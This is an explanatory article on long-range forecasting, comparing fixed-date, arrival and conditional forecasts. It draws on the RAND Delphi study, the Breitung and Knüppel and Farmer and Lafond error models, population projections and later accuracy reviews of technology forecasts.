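# Fifty- and hundred-year forecasts: whether to fix a date or a capability

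## What is a forecast horizon, and what would replace it?

Long-range forecasting means trying to predict what the world will be like, or how likely some event is, many years ahead. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, ten years is one definition of "long-range" in use, but none is generally accepted. Governments and companies want such forecasts because much of what they decide now, such as where to put a city or which weapons to develop, will still affect them decades later. The forecasts they get are usually for a round date, such as 2050 or a hundred years from now.

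A forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2076 has a horizon of fifty years. Critics object that a horizon that long is meaningless, because most of the technology that will matter in 2076 does not exist yet. Some of them would instead forecast which capabilities will arrive, in what order, and what will follow once they exist. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what exactly they want to drop, and versions of the proposal differ more than they seem to.

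### One technology, three questions

Nuclear fusion is a convenient example because people have been forecasting it for more than sixty years. Forecasting its arrival requires a capability milestone, which is a stated ability of a technology that observers can recognise when it is first achieved. One such milestone would be a fusion plant selling electricity to a public grid for twelve months without a break.

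In a fixed-date question, the person asking names the year. The answer may be a probability, as in "How likely is it that a fusion plant will have reached the milestone by the end of 2076?", or a quantity, as in "What share of the world's electricity will come from fusion in 2076?" In an arrival question, the person asking names the milestone and the forecaster supplies the year, as in "In which year does the probability of having reached it come to 50 per cent?" A conditional forecast concerns what happens if or once something else has happened. An example is the answer to "Ten years after the first plant reaches the milestone, what share of electricity will fusion supply?" A forecaster could answer that question carefully without having an opinion on whether fusion will ever work.

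The fixed-date and arrival questions are much closer relatives than they look. Behind both lies an arrival curve, which is the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. Here are five points on an invented one, as a forecaster might draw it in 2026:

| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has been reached |
|---|---|
| 2036 | 10% |
| 2046 | 30% |
| 2056 | 50% |
| 2076 | 70% |
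| 2126 | 85% |

To answer "How likely by 2076?", a forecaster starts with a year and reads a probability off the curve, here 70 per cent. To answer "In which year does it reach 50 per cent?", the forecaster starts with a probability and reads off a year, here 2056. If T is the year of arrival and F(t) is the probability that T is no later than t, the fixed-date answer is F(2076) and the arrival answer is the first t at which F(t) reaches 0.5. A consistent forecaster who has the curve can switch between the two forms without losing information.

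She gains nothing by it either. If she is too uncertain about fusion's far future to say anything about 2076, the curve already includes that uncertainty, and her answer to the arrival question will be a very wide range of years.

A forecaster's 50 per cent year is only one point on a probability curve, so a person who hears only "2056" cannot tell whether the forecaster would put the chance by 2076 at 55 per cent or at 95. The curve may also never reach 50 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that fusion will ever feed a grid can give a probability for any year, but would have to answer "never" when asked for a 50 per cent year.

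### Three ways to drop a horizon

The mildest proposal is to ask when a milestone will arrive instead of whether it will arrive by a given year. As the curve shows, the two questions have the same content. The change might still help if people think more clearly about one wording than the other, but that benefit would be psychological, and the problem of inventions that nobody has made yet would remain.

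A more radical idea is to forecast only the order of milestones, such as whether a fusion plant will feed the grid before somebody builds a battery that can carry a city through the winter. Money depends on this question, and a person might have good reasons for an answer while being bad at predicting dates. Separate arrival curves for the two technologies don't settle the order. If the curves are nearly the same, the two could be equally likely to come first, or one could follow a year behind the other in every plausible future because both wait on the same advance. So a forecast of order can contain information that separate dates leave out. But it omits the gap between the milestones. "The battery comes first" is correct whether fusion follows one year or a century later, and that difference matters to somebody deciding whether to build a gas plant. Some orderings are also true by definition,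 such as a working pilot plant before a commercial one, so forecasting them takes no skill.

The remaining proposal is to forecast what follows from a capability without saying when it will arrive. Such a forecast has no calendar dates, though it often includes intervals, such as "ten years after the first plant". The drawback is that nobody can check the forecast until the capability arrives. On the invented curve, there is a 30 per cent chance that no fusion plant will be on the grid by 2076, and in that case nobody would know after fifty years whether the forecast of fusion's effects was any good.

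An argument for one of these proposals therefore doesn't automatically support the others. If the complaint about uninvented technology is sound, it applies both to forecasts for a fixed date and to forecasts of an arrival year. It may also apply to forecasts of order and consequence, since an unforeseen invention can overtake both milestones or change what follows from them.

### All of these forms were in use by 1964

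Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a year-long experiment with the Delphi technique at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. In a Delphi study, experts fill in questionnaires instead of debating face to face. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, with the reasons behind the unusual ones, and the experts then answer again. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 replied at least once. The study had six panels, each of which went through four rounds.

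The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing 49 inventions that its members considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the next round, each expert divided 100 percentage points for each invention among periods running from 1965 to 2013 and beyond, in effect drawing an arrival curve in coarse steps. The organisers used these answers to calculate the year in which each expert's probability reached 50 per cent. In the third round, they asked directly for that year and for the year in which the probability would reach 90 per cent.

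Controlled fusion power was on the list. The median expert put its 50 per cent year at 1986, and the middle half of the panel's answers fell between 1980 and 2000. That range measures how far the experts disagreed with one another, not how unsure each one was. Measuring each expert's own uncertainty requires the 90 per cent years, which typically lay 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50 per cent years. By that ratio, an event with even odds by 1986 would have reached 90 per cent in about 2004.

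Gordon and Helmer used fixed-date questions as well, where the subject called for them. Nobody waits for a war as one waits for an invention, so they asked the panel on war prevention for the probability of another major war within 10 years and within 25. The median for 10 years was 10 per cent. (For 25 years their summary has 25 per cent and their later commentary 20.)

They also turned arrival years into portraits of a fixed year, which left out the panel's uncertainty. Their sketch of "The World of 2000" said fusion "will be a source of new energy", although about a quarter of the panel had placed even odds at 2000 or later. Three years later, in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) restored rough probabilities. He sorted his statements about the year 2000 into the virtually certain, the very probable and those with a good chance, and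 placed economically competitive fusion among the very probable. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* also had a target year. It listed a hundred innovations, each of which some responsible person expected "before the year 2000", according to a passage quoted by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

Conditional forecasts also date back to the RAND study. Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel when each system would be ready under business as usual, and when it would be ready under a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the crash programme at least halved the expected wait. They then asked for a date with no condition attached, so the experts also had to guess whether anyone would order a crash programme. Precision, measured by how closely the experts agreed, was 30 per cent lower than for the business-as-usual dates. Gordon and Helmer attributed the loss to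 the extra guess about policy. This is a point in favour of conditional forecasts, although experts who agree more closely are not necessarily right.

The same study also includes the undated kind. Next to the dates for fusion, it has a column of possible military uses, including "mobile power plants for tactical use." Gordon and Helmer wrote that column themselves and noted that they did not intend it as a forecast.

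### Why fifty, and why a hundred

The recorded reasons for choosing a horizon of fifty years over forty or seventy mostly concern calendars and audiences. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000, wrote in his opening essay for Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) that much of the attention to that year was due to "the magic of the millennial number". He added that more than three quarters of the Americans then alive could expect to live to see it. Kahn and Wiener's essay in the same issue is titled "The Next Thirty-Three Years" because 2000 was thirty-three years away. A British group chose a round horizon instead of a round year and became the Committee on the Next Thirty Years. A thirty-year horizon stays the same length each time the forecast is renewed, while the distance to a target year shrinks until the year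 arrives.

Bell mentioned one horizon that comes from the subject itself. Rebuilding American cities takes about thirty-five years, so anyone who wants to do it has to look that far ahead. Gordon and Helmer argued similarly that planners in education, urban renewal and weapons procurement already commit themselves ten to fifty years in advance. This is a decent argument for looking decades ahead, but it gives little reason to choose fifty years in particular.

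The thousand-year scenarios are the most candid about their purpose. The Millennium Project, a network of futurists, normally looks 25 years ahead when it explores what could happen and 50 when it considers what ought to happen. In 1999 and 2000 it asked a panel to describe how various factors, from human genetics to space migration, would develop over the next 100, 500 and 1,000 years. *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) traces the exercise to the worldwide celebrations of the year 2000, which had prompted reflection on the past thousand years but little on the next. The project said it was not trying to describe the actual year 3000, so inaccuracy is no objection to the scenarios. It wanted to draw attention to present-day factors that affect long-term survival.

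None of these horizons is based on a measurement of how far ahead forecasts work. Fifty years might be a sensible distance for some subjects, but only by luck.

### What it would take to tell

Measuring that requires some way to settle forecasts, a score and something to compare the score with.

Resolution means judging a question true or false by criteria stated in advance. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that forecasting targets commonly need to be well specified and unambiguously evaluable to be of value. They contrast human-level machine intelligence, a vague target for which no metric existed, with chess, where Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a line of computer chess ratings and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Gordon and Helmer had the same difficulty, and admitted to having asked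 for the exact date of developments that were bound to be gradual. In one case they replaced a loosely worded item about machine intelligence with one about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. A quarter or more of the panel had answered "never" to the original item. After the rewording, the upper quartile came down to 2025, and a further clarification brought it to 2000. Some of that movement may come from the repeated rounds, and Gordon and Helmer claimed no general pattern of success from rewording. Still, a milestone's usefulness depends on how well it is defined, a problem that fixing a date avoids.

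The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, while one who gives 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Adding up the Brier scores for every year gives a score for a whole arrival curve. A forecast that gives only the year by which arrival is 50 per cent likely is harder to judge. If that year was 2056 for fusion reaching the grid, its arrival in 2071 would neither vindicate nor refute the forecast.

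A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast must beat to be informative, such as "no change" or the long-run average. If major wars have broken out in one decade out of ten, anybody can say "10 per cent" every decade and expect an average Brier score of 0.09, so an expert on war must score below 0.09 to add anything. The maximum informative horizon is the longest horizon at which forecasts of a quantity still beat the baseline, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for population as for fusion.

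METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for AI models that is unrelated to forecast horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, and METR keeps the measurements current in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour time horizon can do half of the jobs that take a skilled person two hours. "Task length" would be a less confusing name.

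### The two claims

The claim that far dates are meaningless has support from Gordon and Helmer themselves, who remarked that precise dates beyond 2020 were "clearly not very meaningful" and told their panel at the outset that inventions "not yet visualized" could have a major impact within the fifty years. They went ahead with the study because planners would rely on somebody's guess in any case. Their results show no date beyond which agreement suddenly collapsed. The spread of expert opinion grew in proportion to how far away the event was expected to be, and on average roughly equalled that distance, so for an event expected in 2000 the middle half of the answers ran from about 1988 to 2024. This spread measures how much the experts disagreed, and only the outcomes can show how wrong they were. A testable version of the claim is that, for the things people care about, the maximum informative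 horizon is well short of fifty years.

Beating a baseline may be too narrow a test of a forecast. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper written after many people had imitated the RAND studies, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, regardless of how much uncertainty they convey. By that standard, a very wide arrival curve can be useful if it stops someone from planning on a narrow one.

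The other claim is that milestones do better than dates. This cannot be true for a perfectly consistent forecaster answering about a single technology, since both answers come from the same curve. Any advantage must come from forecasters' inconsistency, from what order and consequences add to a date, or from the decisions that forecasts serve. Suppose a grid operator needs ten years to build the lines for fusion plants. Those ten years are the lead time, the time a response takes from decision to effect. She might use a trigger, an observable condition agreed in advance at which she will decide, such as a pilot plant running for a month. If the trigger reliably comes more than ten years before the first commercial plant, she doesn't need to know the arrival year. If it comes only five years before, she has to start building before the trigger, based on a dated forecast.

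## How far ahead can a forecast still carry information?

Forecasts of an economy's quarterly growth carry information for at most about six months ahead. For the cost of a technology such as solar panels, a simple and fairly well-tested model implies no such limit. This is because growth keeps returning to an average, while the cost of solar panels keeps moving away from where it started. Much of the disagreement about distant dates comes from treating these two kinds of quantity alike.

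### When the average does just as well

Suppose an economy has grown by 0.5 per cent a quarter on average. Someone who knows nothing else about it can forecast 0.5 per cent for every future quarter, and the variance of her errors will equal the variance of growth around its mean. A professional's forecast is uninformative once the variance of its errors is at least that large. This gives a clear statistical meaning to the complaint that a far date is "meaningless".

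Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned the definition into a test. A forecast of growth some number of quarters ahead is uninformative if its mean squared error is at least as large as that of always predicting the long-run mean. They check whether the data rule this out at the shortest horizon, then at each longer one, until they reach a horizon where the data do not. The maximum informative horizon is the last one before that.

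One version of the test compares the forecasts' average squared error with the variance of growth. The other checks whether growth tended to be higher when forecasters had predicted higher growth. The second is easier to pass. Forecasts that are always a percentage point too high can be less accurate than the long-run mean and still distinguish good quarters from bad ones, and a user who knew about the bias could subtract it.

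The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. Breitung and Knüppel used the mean forecast for seven large economies and the euro area, from 1996 to 2016, up to six quarters ahead. For quarterly GDP growth, the median horizon was 1.5 quarters on the squared-error version and 2 on the forgiving one. Most results lay between one and three quarters, although the forgiving version gave four for France and five for Italy. Some forecasts of consumer spending did worse. On the squared-error version, those for Japan and Britain could not beat the average even for the current quarter.

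The average in these comparisons is a demanding baseline because it comes from the same years as the outcomes, so nobody could have known it in advance. In the journal version of the paper, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) added tests against the average available at the time and still concluded that forecasts of the main economic variables are barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

The answer also depends on how one measures growth. Galbraith and Tkacz had earlier estimated that forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth carry little information beyond one quarter, while forecasts of growth over a full year carry some for about four. Part of that gap arises because growth over the twelve months to next June includes quarters that are already over, so the forecaster already knows part of the result. Their working paper, *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, compares economists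 with meteorologists, who normally don't report forecasts beyond the horizon at which they stop being informative. Many economic studies reported forecasts beyond that horizon, often by a wide margin.

Forecasts can still carry some information beyond a measured horizon of two quarters. Suppose 42 per cent of each quarter's deviation from average growth carries over to the next, as Breitung and Knüppel estimated for the United States. A forecaster who knows this rule can explain 18 per cent of the variance one quarter ahead, 3 per cent two quarters ahead and 0.1 per cent four quarters ahead. The share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. When Breitung and Knüppel simulated data of this kind, however, their tests most often put the limit at one quarter, and put it at four or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs. The true horizon may therefore be longer than the measured one, and a better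 forecasting method might extend it. But under this rule, too little information remains after a year to be useful.

A forecast can be accurate but uninformative if it adds nothing to knowing the long-run average, and for some quantities there is little to add. Conrad and Müller (2025) found that the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts are unbiased but contain little information beyond three quarters. In their model, one reason is the bank's success in controlling inflation. When households and firms look ahead, policy holds inflation closer to its target, which leaves less variation to predict. If inflation in 2076 turns out to be 2 per cent, a person who forecasts 2 per cent today will be right, but the forecast will have added nothing if 2 per cent was the long-run average anyway.

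### Why the test needs a stable average

Unlike GDP growth, GDP has no fixed average that it keeps returning to. America's average output since 1950 is such a poor guide to next year's output that almost any forecast beats it, including "the same as this year". As the record gets longer, the variance of output around its average keeps growing, while the error in a one-year forecast stays about the same size. The share of the variance that the forecast seems to explain therefore approaches 100 per cent, whether or not the forecast is any good. For quantities like GDP, Breitung and Knüppel apply their test to the changes from one period to the next.

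A result about changes doesn't carry over to levels. Nobody knows whether growth in the third quarter of 2076 will be above or below average, but the size of the economy in 2076 depends on cumulative growth over about two hundred quarters, and many of the booms and slumps cancel out. With average growth of 0.5 per cent a quarter, the economy would be about 2.7 times as large as it is today. The forecaster who supplied only the average had, by definition, no information about any particular quarter, but their forecast of the level could easily beat "no change".

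How easily depends on how large the errors in such a trend grow over fifty years, which economists who study technology have worked out in some detail.

### The error in a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. On a log scale, equal percentage changes are equal steps. Each year the log cost, y, changes by a fixed drift, μ, plus a random shock, n, with standard deviation K, so y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t). For solar panels, they estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. Costs fall by about 10 per cent in a typical year, but a fall of 22 per cent or a rise of 5 per cent would not be unusual.

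Shocks in this model are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes panels more expensive one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its old trend.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it. The result can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, each with variance K², and τ of them add up to K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy changes, so her estimate has a variance of K²/m. She repeats that mistake in every future year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast error:

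K²(τ + τ²/m)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula in this form. Farmer and Lafond's version includes an extra factor because K is itself an estimate. With thirty years of data, this factor adds about 7 per cent to the variance. New shocks cause more of the error than the misestimated trend while the forecast horizon is shorter than the data record. At longer horizons the trend causes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

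With K at 0.15 and thirty years of data, the variance at ten years is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/30), or 0.30. The standard deviation in log cost is the square root of that, 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in the cost itself. The outcome should lie within that factor of the forecast about two times in three. The factor rises to 5.7 at fifty years and 23 at a hundred.

A factor of 5.7 is large, but it is much smaller than the change being forecast. At a drift of −0.10, the cost falls to about 1/150 of today's in fifty years, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from 1/26 to 1/840. Such a forecast is too imprecise for setting a price, but it is far better than assuming no change.

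A trend forecast compares with a forecast of "no change" in the same way at every horizon. Both miss the new shocks, which contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The no-change forecast also misses the whole drift, so its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ², while the trend forecast's is K²τ + (K²/m)τ². The first terms are equal and τ² cancels from the second, so the trend forecast has the smaller expected error whenever the drift is larger than K/√m, here 0.10 against 0.027. If a trend is clear enough to beat "no change" next year, the model implies that it will also do so in a century. The model has no maximum informative horizon, so if there is one, it must come from the trend breaking.

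### Checking the formula on old prices

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, dozens of chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible date in the past, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast the years that followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years.

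The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice what the simple model implies. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, and they chose the size of the carry-over to make predicted errors match the observed ones. The match in overall size therefore doesn't independently confirm the model. The model's fit to how errors grew with the horizon is better evidence, since a single adjustment had to fit twenty horizons at once.

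With their adjustment, the figures for a technology like solar panels get noticeably worse:

| Horizon | Error factor, simple model | Error factor, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 50 years | 5.7 | 11 |
| 100 years | 23 | about 70 |

All of these figures are one standard deviation, with a K of 0.15 and thirty years of data. The lower rows go far beyond the twenty years that Farmer and Lafond tested. They stopped there because few of their records are long enough to go further, and beyond eleven years they saw signs that costs had fallen more slowly than forecast. They also cite studies of computing suggesting that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

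The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. The test kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, which includes the years being forecast, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones would qualify. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, is among the 13 excluded. Some trends did break among the remaining 53, and the measured errors include those breaks, but they still describe technologies that kept improving. Someone picking a promising technology today should therefore expect larger errors. The method has earned some trust for forecasts twenty years ahead, but at fifty years it gives a sensible lower bound on how wrong a forecast could be.

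### Turning an error in cost into an error in years

The same model can be used to forecast when a milestone will arrive. Suppose the milestone is a solar panel at 1/150 of today's cost, which the trend reaches in about fifty years. In the fiftieth year, the log cost may be one standard deviation too high, which is 1.73 in the simple model. If it then falls by 0.10 a year, it will take another seventeen years to reach the milestone. As a rule of thumb, the error in the date is the error in log cost divided by the yearly drift.

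That gives about 5 years either way for a milestone expected in ten years, 17 years for one expected in fifty, and 31 years for one expected in a hundred. With the carry-over, the fifty-year figure becomes 24. As with the fusion curve, changing the question doesn't change the uncertainty, only whether it is measured in dollars or years.

The rule's symmetry between early and late arrival is only approximate, because long delays are more likely than equally long advances. The fifty-year milestone comes 19 years late if the real drift is one standard deviation slower than the estimate, but only 11 years early if it is one standard deviation faster. If the trend stops altogether, the milestone never arrives.

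Whether the error in cost or the error in date looks worse depends on the speed of the trend. Primary aluminium has become cheaper by only about 2 per cent a year. Putting its drift, volatility and length of record from Farmer and Lafond into the simple formula gives a fifty-year error in cost of a factor of 2.4, much better than for solar panels, but an error of about 43 years in the date of a milestone. For transistors, whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year, the cost after fifty years is uncertain by a factor of 13, but the date of a milestone by only 5 years. These figures illustrate the conversion, and nobody should expect transistors to keep up that pace for another fifty years. A forecaster will look more competent if people ask her for the price of aluminium in a given year or for the date when transistors reach a given price.

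Farmer and Lafond calculated the probability that solar panels would be cheaper than a rival technology in a given year, assuming that the rival cost a third as much in 2013 and would not get any cheaper on average. The probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2024 and keeps rising slowly for decades. An arrival curve would instead show the chance that solar has been cheaper at least once by that year, which is somewhat higher because costs fluctuate and solar could become cheaper, then more expensive again. People who write forecasting questions about anything that can reverse itself therefore need to choose between "in 2040" and "by 2040".

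A forecast can be tied to cumulative production instead of a date. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the unit cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. One can therefore forecast the cost of solar panels after the next three doublings without saying when those will happen. Lafond and colleagues compared this kind of conditional forecast with the time trend on 51 products and technologies, and found that the two performed about equally well. They explained this by showing that if production grows at a steady rate, the doublings come at regular intervals and the formulas for the two error variances become identical.

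The comparison favored the conditional forecast by supplying it with the true future production. That forecast has an advantage only when production speeds up and slows down a lot, which makes it easier to see how cost responds to experience, and production of most of the products didn't vary that much. Unlike the time trend, the conditional forecast can be used to estimate, for example, what would happen to cost if a government doubled its orders, but only if production drives cost down. If cheaper panels lead people to buy more of them, cost also affects production, a problem that Lafond and colleagues acknowledge and set aside.

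### Population, a quantity that moves slowly

Population has a trend too, but demographers have an advantage over people who study solar panels, because everybody who will be over thirty in 2056 has already been born. Someone projecting a country's population thirty years ahead can already count most of the future adults, though she has to guess how many people will die or move and how many children will be born.

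The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared earlier population projections by international agencies with what happened. For individual countries, the average error, ignoring its direction, was about 5 per cent after five years and about 17 per cent after thirty. Projections of the world total were more accurate because errors for different countries partly cancelled out. In the late 1950s, the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was roughly 3 per cent too high after more than forty years.

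The UN's population projection is among the best results in long-range forecasting. It was far more accurate than an assumption of no change, since the world had only about 2.9 billion people when the UN made it. Constant growth is a tougher baseline. Extending the growth rate of the 1950s, a little under 2 per cent a year, would have given between 6.1 and 6.4 billion. The demographic analysis may therefore have improved little on simple extrapolation for the world total. It could have added more for particular countries or age groups, which are the figures a school planner would use.

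An error in a population forecast can also be converted into an error in dates. World population was growing by about 1.3 per cent a year around 2000, and at that rate an error of 3 per cent shifts the date of reaching a given total by a little over two years. When growth slows to 0.1 per cent a year, the same error shifts the date by thirty years. Near a peak the conversion fails, because a population that peaks just below ten billion never reaches ten billion. A forecaster could predict the size of the peak to within a few per cent and still have little idea when it will occur.

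### Adding up a yearly risk

Wars, earthquakes and pandemics have no trend line to extend. What a forecaster may have is a probability for each year. If it is p every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through T years without the event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

An event with an independent 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 9.6 per cent chance of happening at least once in a decade, 39.5 per cent in fifty years and 63.4 per cent in a century. The century figure is below 100 per cent because some centuries would contain several events and others none.

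On these assumptions, the arrival question can be answered only very imprecisely. The median arrival is 69 years away, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 29 to 138 years. A fixed-date question can be answered much more confidently if the date is far enough away, because the probability of arrival rises to 95 per cent by 300 years. The fixed-date question is hardest at 69 years, when the probability is 50 per cent and the best expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 at 300 years. Uncertainty about whether something will have happened can therefore shrink with distance, even though uncertainty about how much something will change grows.

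The 63.4 per cent probability over a century comes entirely from assuming a constant 1 per cent chance each year. The calculation adds no information about the next century, so a forecaster who made up the annual rate has no better basis for the century figure.

Rates that vary from year to year have little effect on the forecast as long as their average is right. Fifty years at 0.5 per cent followed by fifty at 1.5 per cent also give a probability of 63.4 per cent. A rate that keeps falling has a much larger effect. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and falls by 3 per cent of its value each year as people get better at preventing the event. The probability over a century is then 27 per cent, and it eventually levels off at 28 per cent, so the arrival curve never reaches 50 per cent.

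Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the probability of an event over a century. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent. Her average is 1 per cent, which is all she needs to forecast next year. Over a century, the lower rate gives 9.5 per cent and the higher one 85 per cent, so her probability should be the average of the two, 47 per cent. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 63 per cent. She may not be able to resolve her doubt soon from the historical record, because even at a steady 1 per cent a year, more than a third of centuries would pass without an event.

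## How accurate have forecasts of twenty, fifty and a hundred years been?

Researchers who checked forecasts made eleven to thirty-three years ahead report success rates from 14 to 89 per cent. Most of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a success and which forecasts they picked. The clearest evidence is on borders and nuclear weapons, where some forecasters still beat simple rules after twenty-five years. For fifty and a hundred years, there are famous successes and failures, and a set of probabilities for nuclear war that can't be fully checked until 2097.

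### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list is convenient to check because its hundred items share one deadline. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate every item after the deadline had passed. According to Muehlhauser (2017), the panel was eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds who worked independently, using a five-point scale. They gave a 1 to a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to one that might still come true, a 4 to one that was just wrong, and a 5 to one that made them ask "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the hundred items passed, with an average rating of 2 or lower.

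Under this rule, an item could fail even when three quarters of the panel thought it had come true. If six panellists gave a 2 and two gave a 3, for example, the average was 2.25 and the item failed. The scale also combines whether a prediction came true with how good it was, and it has no rating for a dull prediction that came true.

The best-rated items included pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, computers and communication was about 80 per cent correct and every other field was 50 per cent or less. He suggested that computing's steadily rising capabilities and falling costs were already visible as trends in 1967. This fits Farmer and Lafond's cost records, in which transistors had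 one of the clearest trends. However, Albright came up with his explanation after seeing the result.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. They added 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they put each of the original hundred above that. If they gave every item 90 per cent and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent throughout. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" meant as little as 65 per cent, which still gives a score of 0.29.

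Getting 45 out of a hundred forecasts right could still have been impressive if most experts in 1967 had expected only ten to come true. Nobody polled those experts, so there is no baseline to compare the 45 with.

### How one team gets 14 per cent and another 76

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast for their effect on its accuracy. Only the method and the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looked, had a statistically significant effect. Each forecast named a year for an event, and they counted it as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per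 cent of those eleven or more years ahead.

Kott and Perconti (2018) give these scoring details in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* and add that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers. So the 14 per cent, often the most discouraging number in discussions of long-range forecasting, covers only horizons of eleven to twenty years.

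The drop is still striking, because the window widens with the horizon. If typical errors in the date grew in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would stay the same. In Farmer and Lafond's model, errors grow more slowly than that. Either date errors in this collection grew faster than the model implies, or more of the distant events never happened.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while those based on quantitative methods came closest on timing. This gives some support for asking experts whether a capability will arrive and using trend lines to estimate the year. The comparison slightly favors predictions of whether an event will happen, though, because an event without a deadline has unlimited time to occur. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too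 late as too early, so adding a few years to every date wouldn't correct the errors.

Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a far better result with a different rule. They took 81 statements about technology from five publications of the 1990s that described warfare in 2020, including a magazine article, a defence think tank's report and an adventure novel. They counted a statement as entirely true if somebody in any technologically developed country had built a working system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, giving partial credit to statements that were partly right. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

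The average score was 0.76. If half credit or better counts as correct, 81 per cent of the forecasts were correct. The share rises to 89 per cent if a forecast only has to describe an active direction of research in which people have made significant progress, whether or not the system exists. By that standard, a forecast of fusion power could have counted as correct for decades even though nobody had built a power plant. Kott and Perconti's later paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

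| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations for 2000 | 33 | Average panel rating of 2 or better | about 45% |
| Technology events with a named year | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Technology events with a named year | 11–20 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| 81 military technologies for 2020 | 20–30 | System exists by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% |

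Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a technology would arrive in 2016, and it arrived in 2005. The forecast fails under the 30 per cent rule, because the window runs from 2010 to 2022. It succeeds under a rule that requires only that the technology exist by the deadline. A forecaster whose dates are inaccurate but tend to be too late will do poorly under the first rule and very well under the second.

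The way the statements were chosen and edited also affects the results. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess or too sensitive to check in public sources. They also removed caveats, so "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which may have lowered cautious forecasters' scores. One of the 81 statements predicted that an electromagnetic gun would operate on a gunship and another that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was almost bound to be right.

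The forecasters lost no marks when a technology arrived that none of the five sources had mentioned. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of rating vague statements. They are right, because a list can be 76 per cent correct and still omit the weapon that decides the next war.

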